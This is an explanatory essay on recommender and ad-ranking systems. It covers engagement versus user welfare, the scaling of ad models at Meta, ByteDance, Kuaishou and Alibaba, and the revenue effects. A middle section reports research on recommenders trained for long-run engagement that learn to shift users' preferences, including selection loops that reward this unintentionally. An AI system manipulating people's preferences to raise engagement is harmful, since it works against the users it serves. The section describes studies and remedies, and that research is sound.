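| Still more moreish | 0.95 | 10 | 29 | 1 |
| Slightly more again | 0.96 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who tests the second and third rows against the first will see the average session grow from 10 videos to 19 in both tests, but the value to the user almost doubles in one and almost halves in the other. The engineer can't tell which is which from session lengths alone.

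If the company keeps making the content more moreish, sessions lengthen until they reach 30 videos at p = 0.952. At that point the visit is worth nothing to the user, and beyond it the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, the content that produces the longest sessions is worth exactly zero to the user. The company sees one successful experiment after another, and then the user suddenly leaves. In a real population, people would reach their limits at different times, so the company could mistake the departures for ordinary turnover.

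Some moreishness can be good for the user, because content that grabs people is often also more enjoyable. Suppose the value of a video is 3 + p instead of 3, where p is its moreishness. The user then does best at p = 0.68, where he watches about 12 videos and gains 24.7, compared with 20 at p = 0. But a platform that maximises session length will raise p until he watches almost 40 videos and his gain is again zero.

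Engagement can also mislead when the user has no impulsive side. Suppose a user could learn to repair his bicycle from ten videos worth 3 each to him, and watching each one takes time he values at 1. He would gain 20. If the platform instead shows him a padded series of 20 videos worth 1.5 each, he watches twice as many and gains only 10. YouTube's watch-time target had this fault, because it rewarded longer viewing even when the user gained less.

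Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in the model, the most engaging content can differ from the best content only because of extra moreishness or padding. They also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, so whether a platform can rely on engagement depends on its content. For example, if p never exceeds 0.1, every kind of video is worth between 2.9 and 3.1, and the best session for the user lasts ten videos, then the user loses at most 2.3 points out of about 20.

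The model assumes that users correctly predict what a visit will be worth. Someone who always expects to stop after ten videos, and never does, could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count, which a defender of revealed preference would dispute. It gives no estimate of p for any real platform.

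But it does suggest ways to estimate p. A company could ask users how many videos they had meant to watch. If they wanted 10 and watched 19, they watched nine too many, so p/(1 − p) = 9 and p = 0.9. Or the company could survey people after sessions of different lengths. Once sessions are long enough, satisfaction falls with length if p is greater than q and rises if p is smaller. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making unwanted time the new target, because a user who never visits has no unwanted time.

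### Looking for the two selves in data

Surveys produce far less data than clicks do, so four researchers at Meta looked for a better signal within behaviour. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose judging a session by whether the user comes back. They assume that a moreish session makes him likely to return soon, but that the effect fades quickly, whereas the effect of a useful session lasts. In their model, the rate at which he visits at time t is

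λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

μ is his base rate of visits, and the sum runs over his past visits, each at a time t′. For each visit, α₁ depends on how moreish the content was and α₂ on how useful it was. β₁ and β₂ set how fast the two effects fade. The simulations mostly used β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. If time is measured in days, 2% of the moreish effect and 37% of the useful one remain after one day.

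Agarwal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, enough data will separate the two effects as long as they fade at different speeds. They also simulated a user who behaved according to their model. Ranking items by their estimated usefulness gave the user the highest value possible in the simulation. Ranking by engagement gave about half as much, even when the user's impulses and interests conflicted only slightly.

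The method needs a great deal of data. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all for a single simulated user. Somebody who opens an app 20 times a day would take 140 years to produce that many sessions. Pooling data from similar users, as the researchers suggest, would help, but not with lasting habits. When the moreish effect faded as slowly as the useful one, the method could not separate them, and the researchers acknowledge that people may keep returning to a platform that does not serve their long-term goals.

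Anwar and colleagues use ratings as well as choices. They assume that each item has some "enrichment", which is what the user really wants from it, and some "temptation", which is its immediate appeal. People give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose one, so comparing ratings with choices can reveal the difference. The model also includes whatever the user might do instead of using the platform. He picks the option with the highest choice score:

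choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

One of their examples involves a user who might otherwise gamble online. The version here uses invented numbers and λ = 0.25, so temptation counts three times as much as enrichment.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7.0 |
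| Online gambling (off the platform) | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |

If the platform recommends only the lecture, the user gambles instead and gains nothing. If it recommends the science show, he watches that and gains 5. If it then adds cat videos, he watches those instead and gains only 1. An extra recommendation can therefore make him worse off, which could not happen if he always chose what was best for him. Recommending only worthy things can also fail. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

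Their algorithm recommends the item with the best expected result, taking into account how likely the user is to choose it. They tested it on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings, where it did better than ranking by ratings or by clicks. MovieLens has no record of which films people were offered and turned down, so the researchers simulated the choices. They also assumed that ratings reflect enrichment alone. Because the simulated viewers followed the researchers' own model, the test could not show whether real viewers do.

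Another of their simulations counts against the critics of engagement optimisation. Ranking by clicks was better for users than ranking by ratings when the alternatives off the platform were less enriching and more tempting, because it kept users away from those alternatives.

### In defence of revealed preference

Nobody has to open TikTok. Someone who has used it every evening for five years has had about 1,800 chances to reconsider, most of them when he was not in the middle of a video, and he knows how the previous evenings went. If the app made him worse off by his own standards, he could delete it in a few seconds, and it is condescending to assume that he would be too weak to do so. There is also evidence that consumers gain from systems that learn from their behaviour. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field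 experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, which found that personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a uniform list of bestsellers, though the gains were uneven.

The two-selves model already allows for people leaving. At p = 0.95, the user in the table returns for a session worth 1, although the company could have given him one worth 20. His return shows that the app is better than his alternatives, which may be poor at eleven at night. A rival with better ranking would raise the value an app must offer to bring him back, but his friends and favourite uploaders may not be on the rival's app. The field experiment likewise compared personalised rankings with a list of bestsellers, and personalisation could beat that list but still fall well short of the best ranking available.

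A defender can also argue that surveys are worse evidence than behaviour, because people describe the viewer they would like to be. *Lawrence of Arabia* sat unwatched for four months, and a system that relied on the order would have followed it with more four-hour epics. Regret is biased too. A man who stayed up late feels the tiredness in the morning but no longer has the fun, so his judgement then may be as one-sided as it was the night before. Ekstrand and Willemsen concede that behaviour is very good at predicting future behaviour, and they quote the view of Xavier Amatriain, who had worked at Netflix, that it is "almost always" a better signal than what users say. People also rarely use controls such as "See less often" buttons to complain, according to research cited in *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025).

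These are good reasons not to use surveys to choose the next video, but they are weaker objections to using surveys to compare two versions of a ranking. If a company randomly assigns users to the two versions and asks everyone the same question, random errors average out over many answers. Overstated satisfaction also cancels out if it is equal in both groups. It won't be equal if one version shows more documentaries and people like to say they enjoyed documentaries, so the question's wording still matters. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend a similar use, in which the company checks whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction, and relies on engagement where they do.

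The remaining objection is that engineers have no authority to decide that a user who keeps choosing comedy should have less of it. Engineers have their own tastes and politics, and their employers have commercial interests. A company that claims to know what its users "really" want could use the claim to justify almost anything. In one example from the paper by Anwar and colleagues, a student is putting off revising for an exam, and the algorithm recommends something dull so that he will go back to studying. The researchers would ask users about their lives off the platform, but the system would still decide when to recommend something dull.

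A platform still has to choose the weights in its ranking score, and a weight of 27 on a reply is no more neutral than a weight of one. Following a user's stated wishes is also different from overruling him. If he tells the app in the afternoon to stop at half past eleven, and it keeps playing because he is still watching, it has gone against his instruction. The objection about overruling users is much stronger when the user has said nothing, because the company would be acting on its own guess about what he would want on reflection.

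The defence therefore refutes the claim that engagement is no evidence of welfare. But the critics' main point still holds. A rise in engagement does not show that users are better off than before, even if all of them are better off with the app than without it.

### Do recommender systems change people to make them predictable?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks will learn to change users' preferences so that they become more predictable. In the two-selves model, by contrast, the user's preferences stay the same and the platform serves the wrong ones. A system can get more clicks from someone if it can predict what he will click on. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. If so, the algorithm could get more clicks by making people more extreme.

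Whether an algorithm has such a reason depends on what its training rewards. Suppose a user clicks on 10% of football clips and 8% of clips of politicians shouting at each other. A week of watching the politicians would make him angrier, and he would then click on 14% of the shouting clips. The platform shows him 100 clips a week for two weeks.

| Policy | Clicks in week 1 | Clicks in week 2 | Total |
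|---|---|---|---|
| Football both weeks | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Shouting both weeks | 8 | 14 | 22 |

A system that ranks by the predicted chance of the next click will show the user football in the first week, because 10% is more than 8%, and again in the second week, because he hasn't changed. A system trained to maximise total clicks over the fortnight will show him the shouting, if it has enough data to discover that people change in this way. This requires reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions by the reward that follows over time, or an equivalent method. It also requires that users can be changed.

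Training does not steer the click models described so far towards the changes in users that would bring in the most clicks later, because it scores each row of the log separately. If Monday's recommendations made a user more predictable on Tuesday, the error on Tuesday's rows would be lower, but Monday's recommendations would get no credit for it. Such a model can still change people as a side effect, for example by showing football to a mild fan until he becomes a keen one.

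In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike showed how that tendency could arise unintentionally. They built a simple game in which one action increases the immediate reward but reduces the reward at the next step. Programs trained only on the immediate reward generally took that action, as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst-performing programs with copies of the best. Programs that gave up immediate rewards for later ones did best over longer periods, so this behaviour could spread even though no individual program was trained for it. Moving programs between copies of the game, so that they did not benefit from changes they had made themselves, reduced the problem.

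Companies have an outer loop too. They run competing models on different groups of users for weeks and launch the one that does best. When ByteDance judged its new Douyin model by active days, it measured what people did after the model had had time to affect them. Such a test could select for changes in users without anyone intending it, because a model that happened to make them more compulsive could win. This selection is much weaker than in the experiment, because a company tests only a handful of models designed by people, while the experiment's programs went through many rounds of copying.

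Some engineers have also trained recommender systems directly for long-run reward. *PrefRec* (2022), a proposal for increasing long-term engagement, cites earlier work that used reinforcement learning to recommend news (2018) and to optimise long-term engagement (2019). In 2019, Google researchers reported live tests on YouTube of SlateQ, a reinforcement-learning method. Russell's argument applies much more directly to these systems than to a click predictor, though training for long-run engagement equally rewards finding things that users go on liking.

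In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. Recommenders trained for long-run engagement had an incentive to shift those preferences towards ones that were easier to satisfy. The researchers trained a model on past interactions to predict how a recommender would change users before it was deployed. They then penalised changes that went too far from a baseline they considered safe, such as how preferences would have drifted without interference. The penalised recommenders avoided the manipulation and still got engagement. The simulation shows that the argument is coherent and that a remedy could work, but the researchers chose how easily the users' preferences would change.

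Changes in what people watch are weak evidence that their preferences have changed. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) simulates a system that learns from behaviour it has influenced. The users' preferences stay fixed, but their behaviour becomes more alike and they get less value from it. So a man who watches football after his feed narrows to it may still want the same things as before, but be shown fewer of them.

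In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Naijia Liu and colleagues tested whether video recommendations change people's policy opinions. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos on issues such as gun control and the minimum wage. In four experiments with almost 9,000 participants, they altered YouTube's actual recommendations so that some people got a balanced choice of videos and others got a slanted one. Even these heavy-handed changes had limited effects on participants' opinions.

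This is good evidence against the idea that a session of one-sided recommendations will radicalise an ordinary viewer. It also makes Russell's example of political extremism less plausible, because a system can't get more clicks by making people more extreme if its recommendations barely change their views. But the exposure was short, and a small effect could build up, as the effect of ads on Pandora's listeners did. Experiments that changed people's real Facebook and Instagram feeds for three months around the 2020 US election also found little change in political attitudes. This makes a large cumulative effect on opinions less likely, though three months is short compared with years of use. Opinions on gun control may also be harder to change than a taste for clips of politicians shouting, and in the invented example the extra clicks came only from that taste.

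## 2019 to 2026: why advertising models keep growing

The companies that rank posts and ads keep enlarging their models. Google's 2013 model for search ads had billions of coefficients. GEM, Meta's main advertising model, has trillions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the computation used to train it rose fourfold in 12 months, according to a 2026 engineering post by Meta. One reason for the growth is that engineers have found designs that gain more from size than the standard models of 2019, which improved only to a limited extent when parameters were added. The other is that Meta takes in about 60 billion dollars a quarter, so a tiny improvement in its predictions can pay for many computer chips.

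### A list of numbers for every user and ad

An ad model has to represent things such as individual users, ads and Facebook pages as numbers. Google's 2013 model gave each of its features a single coefficient. Most later models give each user or ad an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often a hundred or so. Training adjusts these numbers a little after each example, as it did the coefficients.

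Suppose the lists have only two numbers. A user has (0.9, 0.2), an ad for running shoes has (1.0, 0.1) and an ad for a fishing rod has (0.1, 1.0). To compare two lists, the model multiplies the first numbers together, multiplies the second numbers together, and adds the results. The user scores 0.92 with the shoes and 0.29 with the rod, so the model predicts that he is more likely to click on the ad for the shoes. Nobody decides what the two numbers stand for. Training moves a user's list towards the lists of ads he clicks on, so people with similar habits end up with similar lists. The model can then predict how somebody will respond to an ad he has never seen.

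In 2019 Maxim Naumov and colleagues at Facebook published DLRM, short for "deep learning recommendation model", and the name now covers a family of similar designs. DLRM stores its lists in embedding tables, with a row for each user, ad or page. Each time an ad is shown, it looks up the relevant rows, and a small neural network turns numerical facts, such as the user's age, into one more row. DLRM then compares every pair of rows, as in the example, and a second neural network turns the results into the probability of a click.

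Nearly all the parameters of such a model are in the tables. A table with a billion rows of 128 numbers holds 128 billion parameters, and a model can have hundreds of tables. *Predictable Scaling* (Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ranking models at Meta that use about 700 features of this kind. But for one showing of an ad, the model uses only one or a few rows from each table, so engineers call these parameters sparse. They call the neural network parameters dense because the model uses them every time. GEM has trillions of sparse parameters and billions of dense ones. A trillion-parameter language model would need far more computation for each prediction than an ad model with a trillion parameters in tables.

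Larger tables help only up to a point. If a table has too few rows, several ads share one and the model cannot distinguish them, but a table that is too large makes the model overfit, learning chance patterns in its training data. For example, if three people have clicked on an ad, the model has only three clicks from which to learn the numbers in that ad's row, however many numbers there are. Meta describes this trade-off in a 2026 post about its Adaptive Ranking Model.

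Newsha Ardalani and colleagues measured the limits in *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models* (2022). A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size, its data or the computation used. As Wesanekar and colleagues summarise the result, the quality of DLRM followed a power law plus a constant, and adding parameters stopped helping before adding data did. A curve of this kind has the form

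error = c + a × N^(−b)

where N is the number of parameters. The constant c is a floor that no number of parameters can lower. With invented values of c = 0.78, a = 0.02 and b = 0.3, and N counted in multiples of the starting size, normalized entropy (NE) begins at 0.80. A model ten times as large scores 0.790, one a hundred times as large 0.785, and one a thousand times as large 0.7825. Each tenfold increase brings half the improvement of the one before.

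Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance later had the same experience with dense parameters. When they enlarged the neural networks of a plain DLRM from 8.7 million parameters to 95 million, its AUC (a measure of ranking accuracy) for predicting whether people would finish a video improved by only 0.15%. Their own design, RankMixer, had 107 million parameters and improved AUC by 0.64% over the same starting point. So the limit was partly due to the design, and a better design could raise it.

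### Events in order

In 2024, Meta researchers reported steadier gains from two designs. Wukong, by Buyun Zhang and colleagues, stacks layers that each combine the results of the layer below. One layer can combine two facts, such as "young user" and "evening", and the next can combine two such pairs, so the model can learn that young users on phones click on game ads in the evening. HSTU, by Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues, processes a user's actions as a sequence, much as a language model processes the words of a text. Both designs improved according to a power law as the models grew, without the early levelling-off that Ardalani and colleagues had found. ByteDance's engineers, who were promoting a rival design, reported that the computation Wukong needed rose faster than its accuracy justified.

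Sequences matter because the older models worked mainly from summaries. An engineer would choose a count, such as the number of watch ads a user had clicked on in the past month, and give that to the model. Suppose two men have each clicked on five watch ads. One then bought a watch yesterday, and the other has been comparing prices since. Their click counts are the same, but only the second is likely to buy. Engineers could add features for recent purchases and price comparisons, but they would have to think of each one. A sequence model takes the events themselves as input, with their times, and can find such patterns in the data.

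It does so with attention, the operation at the core of language models. Suppose the model is scoring a watch ad for a man whose last three actions were looking at a watch, watching a football clip and liking a photo. The model gives each action a relevance score, such as 2, 0 and 0, and converts the scores into weights by taking e², e⁰ and e⁰ and dividing each by their sum. The watch gets a weight of 79%, and the football clip and the photo get about 11% each. For an ad for football boots, the same three actions would get different weights. A model that compresses the history into a fixed summary beforehand can't adapt that summary to the ad.

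Comparing every event with every other takes a million comparisons for a history of 1,000 events and 25 million for one of 5,000. Many of these comparisons are unnecessary. In *EST*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) blocked some of the comparisons in a model for Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. AUC fell by 0.01% when the model couldn't compare past events with each other, and by 0.20% when it couldn't compare the ad and the user's profile with past events. For GEM, Meta divided each history into blocks of 64 events and compared events only within their block. This reduces the comparisons for 5,000 events from 25 million to 320,000, and Meta reports no loss of quality.

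### What ten times the computation buys

The most detailed published measurements of how ad models improve with size come from *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper, from Meta, describes a sequence model of the same name that predicts clicks and conversions. The researchers varied only the part of the system that processes the user's history, and usually trained each version on 30 billion examples. Normalised entropy (NE), a measure of prediction error, fell each time they lengthened the history, from 200 events up to 1,600, and the drop was larger in models with more layers.

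With places for 1,000 events, an even mixture of ads viewed and conversions worked best. Using only conversions raised NE by 0.105%, because most people buy so rarely that the model had to use old purchases. Using only views raised it by 0.15%, because a view is weak evidence of what a person wants.

Xiong and colleagues also gave the model descriptions of each ad or post, made by language models and image-processing systems. A new ad has no record of clicks, but its description lets the model connect it with older ads for similar things. The descriptions also made extra layers more useful. Four layers gave an NE 0.07 percentage points lower than one layer without the descriptions, and 0.118 points lower with them. Even the smaller gain is more than three times the 0.02% that Xiong and colleagues consider enough to affect revenue measurably, so "prerequisite" for scaling, their term for such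 descriptions, is too strong.

Overall, the improvement followed a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the computation:

change in NE = −α × log₁₀(computation) + β

Here β is a constant, and α is how much NE falls when computation rises tenfold. For the large model, α was about 0.1 percentage points whether the engineers added layers, widened them or lengthened the history. About half of the improvement carried over to the smaller model that chooses the ads. Extrapolating from those two figures gives this table:

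| Computation | Fall in NE, large model | Fall in NE, model that chooses ads | Computation added in this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 9 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.10% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.15% | 900 |

Meta wrote in August 2026 that this scaling law "shows no signs of saturation". That can be true while returns diminish severely. The trend has continued, but each further gain of the same size takes ten times as many resources as the last.

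Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern at Alibaba with a different formula. They measured how much better their model ranked each user's own list of items than a simple baseline did. The gain, in percent, was about 0.61 × C^0.12, where C is the computation in billions of operations for a batch of 60 predictions. Raising C tenfold, from 5 to 50, increased the gain by about a third, from 0.74% to 0.98%.

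Finding improvements now takes less computation, which partly offsets this. Engineers must train a model with a change before launching it, which can take thousands of GPU-hours at full size. Wesanekar and colleagues instead tested changes on scaled-down copies of two Meta models and used the results to predict what would happen at full size, which cut the computation by 79% to 88%. On the smaller of the two models, the method correctly ranked the changes that mattered, but there were only six of them.

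### Trained large, served small

Training a model can take weeks, but the system has to rank thousands of candidate ads before the user's screen finishes loading, and it does this trillions of times a day. According to Wesanekar and colleagues, a foundation model at Meta (a large model whose results improve many smaller ones) needs about 118 billion operations for each prediction, 35 times as many as an ordinary ranking model. Meta therefore trains its largest model, GEM, on thousands of GPUs and transfers what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models, which for most purposes choose and serve the ads.

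One method is knowledge distillation, in which a small model is trained on the large model's predictions as well as on what users did. Suppose two people see a watch ad and neither buys the watch. The log labels both outcomes 0, but GEM might have estimated a 2% chance of a purchase for the first person, who had been comparing watches all week, and 0.01% for the second. Training on these estimates gives the small model information missing from the labels, which helps most when purchases are rare. The estimates can be out of date by the time the small model uses them, so Meta adds a component that corrects them using the latest outcomes. Meta also reuses GEM's embeddings and some of its parts in the small models.

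In a 2025 post, Meta reported that GEM had raised ad conversions in the second quarter of that year by 5% on Instagram and 3% in Facebook's feed. To build it, Meta had increased its effective training computation 23-fold, using 16 times as many GPUs and getting 1.43 times as much work out of each. The further fourfold increase by 2026 also came partly from efficiency. GEM previously used about a tenth of its GPUs' theoretical capacity, and now uses 20% to 25%. At twice the efficiency, four times the computation would need only twice as many chips of the same speed.

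Three-quarters of the capacity still goes unused, partly because people's histories differ so much in length. GPUs work fastest on blocks of equal size. If one user has 200 events and another has 10,000, the simple solution is to pad the first history with blanks to match the second, but then almost half of the work is on blanks. Meta wrote its own software to skip the blanks. The GPUs also have to exchange results constantly, and some finish early and wait for the others.

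LLaTTE, which Meta has built into GEM, divides the work differently. After a user does something that reveals a lot about them, usually a purchase or other conversion, a large model condenses thousands of their past events into a list of 2,048 numbers and stores it. When the user next opens Facebook, a small model combines the list with up to about 400 recent events of each type and scores the ads. The large model does more than 45 times as much computation on the history as the small one, but this doesn't make users wait longer because its result is already stored.

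Dividing the work between two models loses half of the improvement, because the large model condenses a person's history without information about which ads will later compete for their attention. A visit to a fishing shop last spring, for example, would matter for fishing-rod ads and little else, so the 2,048 numbers may not include it. Even so, the two models together lowered NE by about 0.25% and raised conversions on Facebook's feed and Reels (its short videos) by 4.3%, according to Xiong and colleagues. Such a small change in error can have a much larger effect on conversions because NE averages over all showings of ads, most of which lead to nothing under any model, while the auction depends on the order of the few best candidates.

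The Adaptive Ranking Model goes back to using a very large model when choosing an ad, but only for requests it estimates would benefit. It sends the rest to models that need less computation. The large model has around a trillion parameters and returns results in roughly a tenth of a second. Much of the reduction in computation comes from processing the user's history once instead of once per ad. If processing the history takes 9 units of work and each ad takes 1, then scoring 500 ads takes 5,000 units the old way and 509 the new way.

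Meta launched the larger model on Instagram in late 2025 and reports 3% more conversions and a 5% higher click-through rate "for targeted users". These figures don't show how much either rose across Instagram as a whole. If these users saw the same number of ads as before, conversions per click fell by about 2% (1.03 / 1.05 = 0.981). The model would then have produced more conversions, but also more clicks that didn't lead to one.

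Adding these gains together would be a mistake. Meta's August 2026 post gives cumulative increases in conversions of 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook from LLaTTE and other changes combined. The Facebook figure is lower than the 4.3% that Xiong and colleagues report for LLaTTE on Facebook's feed and Reels. The tests may have covered different parts of Facebook, different periods or different baselines, but Meta doesn't publish enough detail for outsiders to check.

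### Tests of size with real money

Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with over 400 million users, is one of the few companies to have published how changing only a model's size affects revenue. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its model, GR4AD, which works more like a language model than a click model. The researchers gave each ad a three-part code, and ads for similar products usually share the first part. The model generates the most promising codes one part at a time, and the system looks up the matching ads.

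Four sizes of the model were tested on live traffic against Kuaishou's older DLRM-type system. The smallest, with 0.03 billion parameters, raised ad revenue by 2.13%, and the largest, with 0.32 billion, raised it by 4.43%. The largest therefore earned about 2.3% more than the smallest (1.0443 / 1.0213 = 1.0225), with almost eleven times as many parameters.

Kuaishou nevertheless uses a version with 0.16 billion parameters for its full traffic. When its engineers raised the number of candidate codes that this version keeps at each step from 128 to 1,024, the revenue gain increased from 2.33% to 4.21%. The largest model had kept 512, so doubling the parameters gained little more than the smaller model could get from a wider search. The company has to answer each request in under a tenth of a second. It widens the search by 60% at times of day when few people are online and chips would otherwise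 be idle.

Much of GR4AD's gain also came from what the engineers trained it to do. A general-purpose design of the same kind raised revenue by 1.68%, and better codes for the ads brought this to 1.92%. The engineers then gave more weight to examples from users worth more to advertisers, and more to purchases than to clicks. They also rewarded the model for ads with higher expected revenue, and the gain rose to 4.01%. Changing the objective to favour revenue thus contributed about two percentage points, almost as much as the elevenfold difference in size, so better prediction of what people want does not explain the whole gain.

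The results at ByteDance and Alibaba are similar in size. ByteDance replaced a model that had 16 million dense parameters with a RankMixer that had about 1.1 billion, and its measure of value to advertisers rose by 3.90%. At Alibaba, the click-through rate in the main test rose by 1.22% and revenue per thousand views rose by 3.27%. Revenue per click must therefore have risen by about 2% (1.0327 / 1.0122 = 1.020), so most of the extra revenue came from higher revenue per click rather than from additional clicks.

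ByteDance's case also shows how a company can enlarge a model without making users wait. The time a prediction takes is roughly

time = parameters × operations per parameter ÷ (share of the chip in use × speed of the chip)

The new model had 70 times as many parameters as the old one but used 3.6 times fewer operations for each, so the total work rose about 20-fold. The time taken barely changed, from 14.5 to 14.3 milliseconds, because the new model used 45% of the chip's capacity instead of 4.5%, and less precise numbers doubled the chip's speed. Chip use can't rise tenfold again from 45%, so another 20-fold increase would require more or faster chips.

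All these figures come from companies testing their own systems. Outsiders have neither the data nor the users to repeat the tests, and a company has little reason to publish a larger model that failed. Revenue tests have another weakness, which Google's search engineers had also run into. When half of the users get the new model, advertisers often pay for ads to both halves from the same budget. If the new model spends more of a shoe seller's 1,000 dollars on its half, less is left for the other half, and the difference in revenue between them overstates what the company will gain when everybody gets the new model. Some companies avoid this by dividing each budget between the two halves.

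### What one per cent is worth

Meta's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 60.8 billion dollars, nearly all of it from advertising. One per cent of that revenue is 608 million dollars a quarter, or 2.4 billion a year.

A rough calculation compares this with the cost of a model. Suppose a company runs 5,000 GPUs continuously for a year, at an invented price of 3 dollars an hour each. That costs 131 million dollars (5,000 × 8,760 × 3). Meta would recover this if the model raised its revenue by 0.054%. A company with a hundredth of Meta's revenue would need 5.4%, more than any of the revenue gains reported above. The calculation leaves out engineers' salaries, failed experiments and the computers that serve the ads, so the real threshold is higher. But it explains why a company of Meta's size would pay ten times as much for the next 0.1% of NE while a smaller one would not. Meta's capital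 spending is a poor guide to the cost of its ad models, because it also covers the company's work on general AI.

An increase in conversions does not bring an equal increase in revenue. A 4.3% increase in all of Meta's revenue would be over 10 billion dollars a year, but Xiong and colleagues value their 4.3% increase in conversions at hundreds of millions. One reason is that Facebook's feed and Reels are only part of Meta's business. Another is probably that advertisers have budgets. If a shoe seller spends 1,000 dollars a month and gets 104 sales instead of 100, each sale costs him 9.62 dollars instead of 10, but he still spends 1,000 dollars. Meta earns more only if he then raises his budget or moves money from another platform. So the advertiser may be the first to gain from a better model, and the platform's gain depends on how advertisers react. The tests described here include no data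 on price or quality, so they can't be used to judge how much buyers gain.

Apple gave Meta another reason to build larger models. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and many people refuse. As a result, Meta could no longer see many of the purchases that followed its ads. In February 2022 David Wehner, then its finance chief, estimated that the change would cost Meta about $10 billion in revenue that year. Meta can still record what people do on Facebook, and a model that learns more from those records can make up for part of the loss. GEM fits this description well, since it learns from ordinary posts as well as ads and from histories thousands of events long. However, Meta's 2025 post on GEM doesn't mention Apple, and ByteDance, Kuaishou and Alibaba also built larger models, so Apple's rules are at most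 part of the explanation.

### What the companies measured

| System | Test on past data | Test on live users |
|---|---|---|
| GEM (Meta) | Efficiency of training | Conversions |
| LLaTTE (Xiong and colleagues) | NE | Conversions |
| Adaptive Ranking Model (Meta) | Efficiency of serving | Conversions, click-through rate |
| GR4AD (Xue and colleagues) | Accuracy of the ad codes | Revenue, conversion rate, ads delivered for small advertisers |
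| RankMixer (Zhu and colleagues) | AUC | Advertiser value; in the feed, active days, time, likes, comments and finished videos |
| EST (Liu and colleagues) | AUC, overall and for each user | Click-through rate, revenue per thousand views |

Every entry in the last column concerns what people chose or what the company and its advertisers earned. None of these accounts reports a survey of buyers, the share of products they returned, or whether they could have bought the same product for less elsewhere.

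Some of the measures are closer to users' interests than others. ByteDance followed people for eight months, long enough for many who disliked the new feed to use the app less. Active days rose overall, by 1.74% among people who had seldom used the app and 0.14% among those who had used it most. If the gain had come mainly from heavy users who could not stop, the pattern would probably have been the reverse. Still, active days rise whether infrequent users return because the videos are better or because they are forming a habit.

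Xue and colleagues write that more precise modelling of interests "enhanced the user experience", and they conclude that the platform, advertisers and users all benefited. Their evidence for the improved experience is a 10.17% rise in the conversion rate of ads. But the engineers had rewarded GR4AD for expected revenue, and the conversion rate would also rise if the model had become better at finding people who buy on impulse.

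The screening that Wesanekar and colleagues describe predicts how each proposed change would affect NE, so it too leaves out users' satisfaction. They defer online measures to future work. If engineers used the screening to decide which changes to try on real people, a change that reduced regretted purchases but left NE unchanged would never reach a live test.

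## 2024 to 2026: whether better prediction helps or harms the user

More accurate predictions of clicks and purchases help users if what they click on and buy tends to be good for them, and harm them if it tends to be bad for them.

### One video out of a hundred

This illustration uses invented numbers. An app can show a user any of 100 videos. Each has a value to him, u, as he would judge it on reflection. Each also has a pull, t, which makes him more likely to watch but does him no good, such as a thumbnail that promises a fight. His engagement with the video is the sum of the two:

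e = u + t

Value and pull both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero, so a video with a value of zero is average and one with a negative value is worse than average. The app predicts e for every video and shows the one with the highest prediction. The predictions have a correlation of r with e, where an r of 0 is guesswork and an r of 1 is perfect prediction. They contain no information about u beyond what e contains.

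The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prediction stands that far above the average one. Because the predictions are imperfect, the video's actual engagement is only r × 2.51 standard deviations above average. Each extra unit of engagement comes with Cov(u, e) / SD(e)² units of value on average. SD is the standard deviation, and Cov(u, e) is the covariance, which is positive if value and engagement tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Multiplying these together gives

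expected value shown = r × 2.51 × Cov(u, e) / SD(e)

Suppose value has a standard deviation of 1, pull has a standard deviation of 2, and the two are uncorrelated. Then Cov(u, e) is 1 and SD(e) is √5, or about 2.24. If instead videos with more pull tend to have less value, with a correlation of −0.6, Cov(u, e) is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and SD(e) is about 1.61.

| Value of the video shown | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
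|---|---|---|
| Pull unrelated to value | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Pull correlated −0.6 with value | −0.16 | −0.22 |
| App predicts value itself, equally well | 1.25 | 1.76 |

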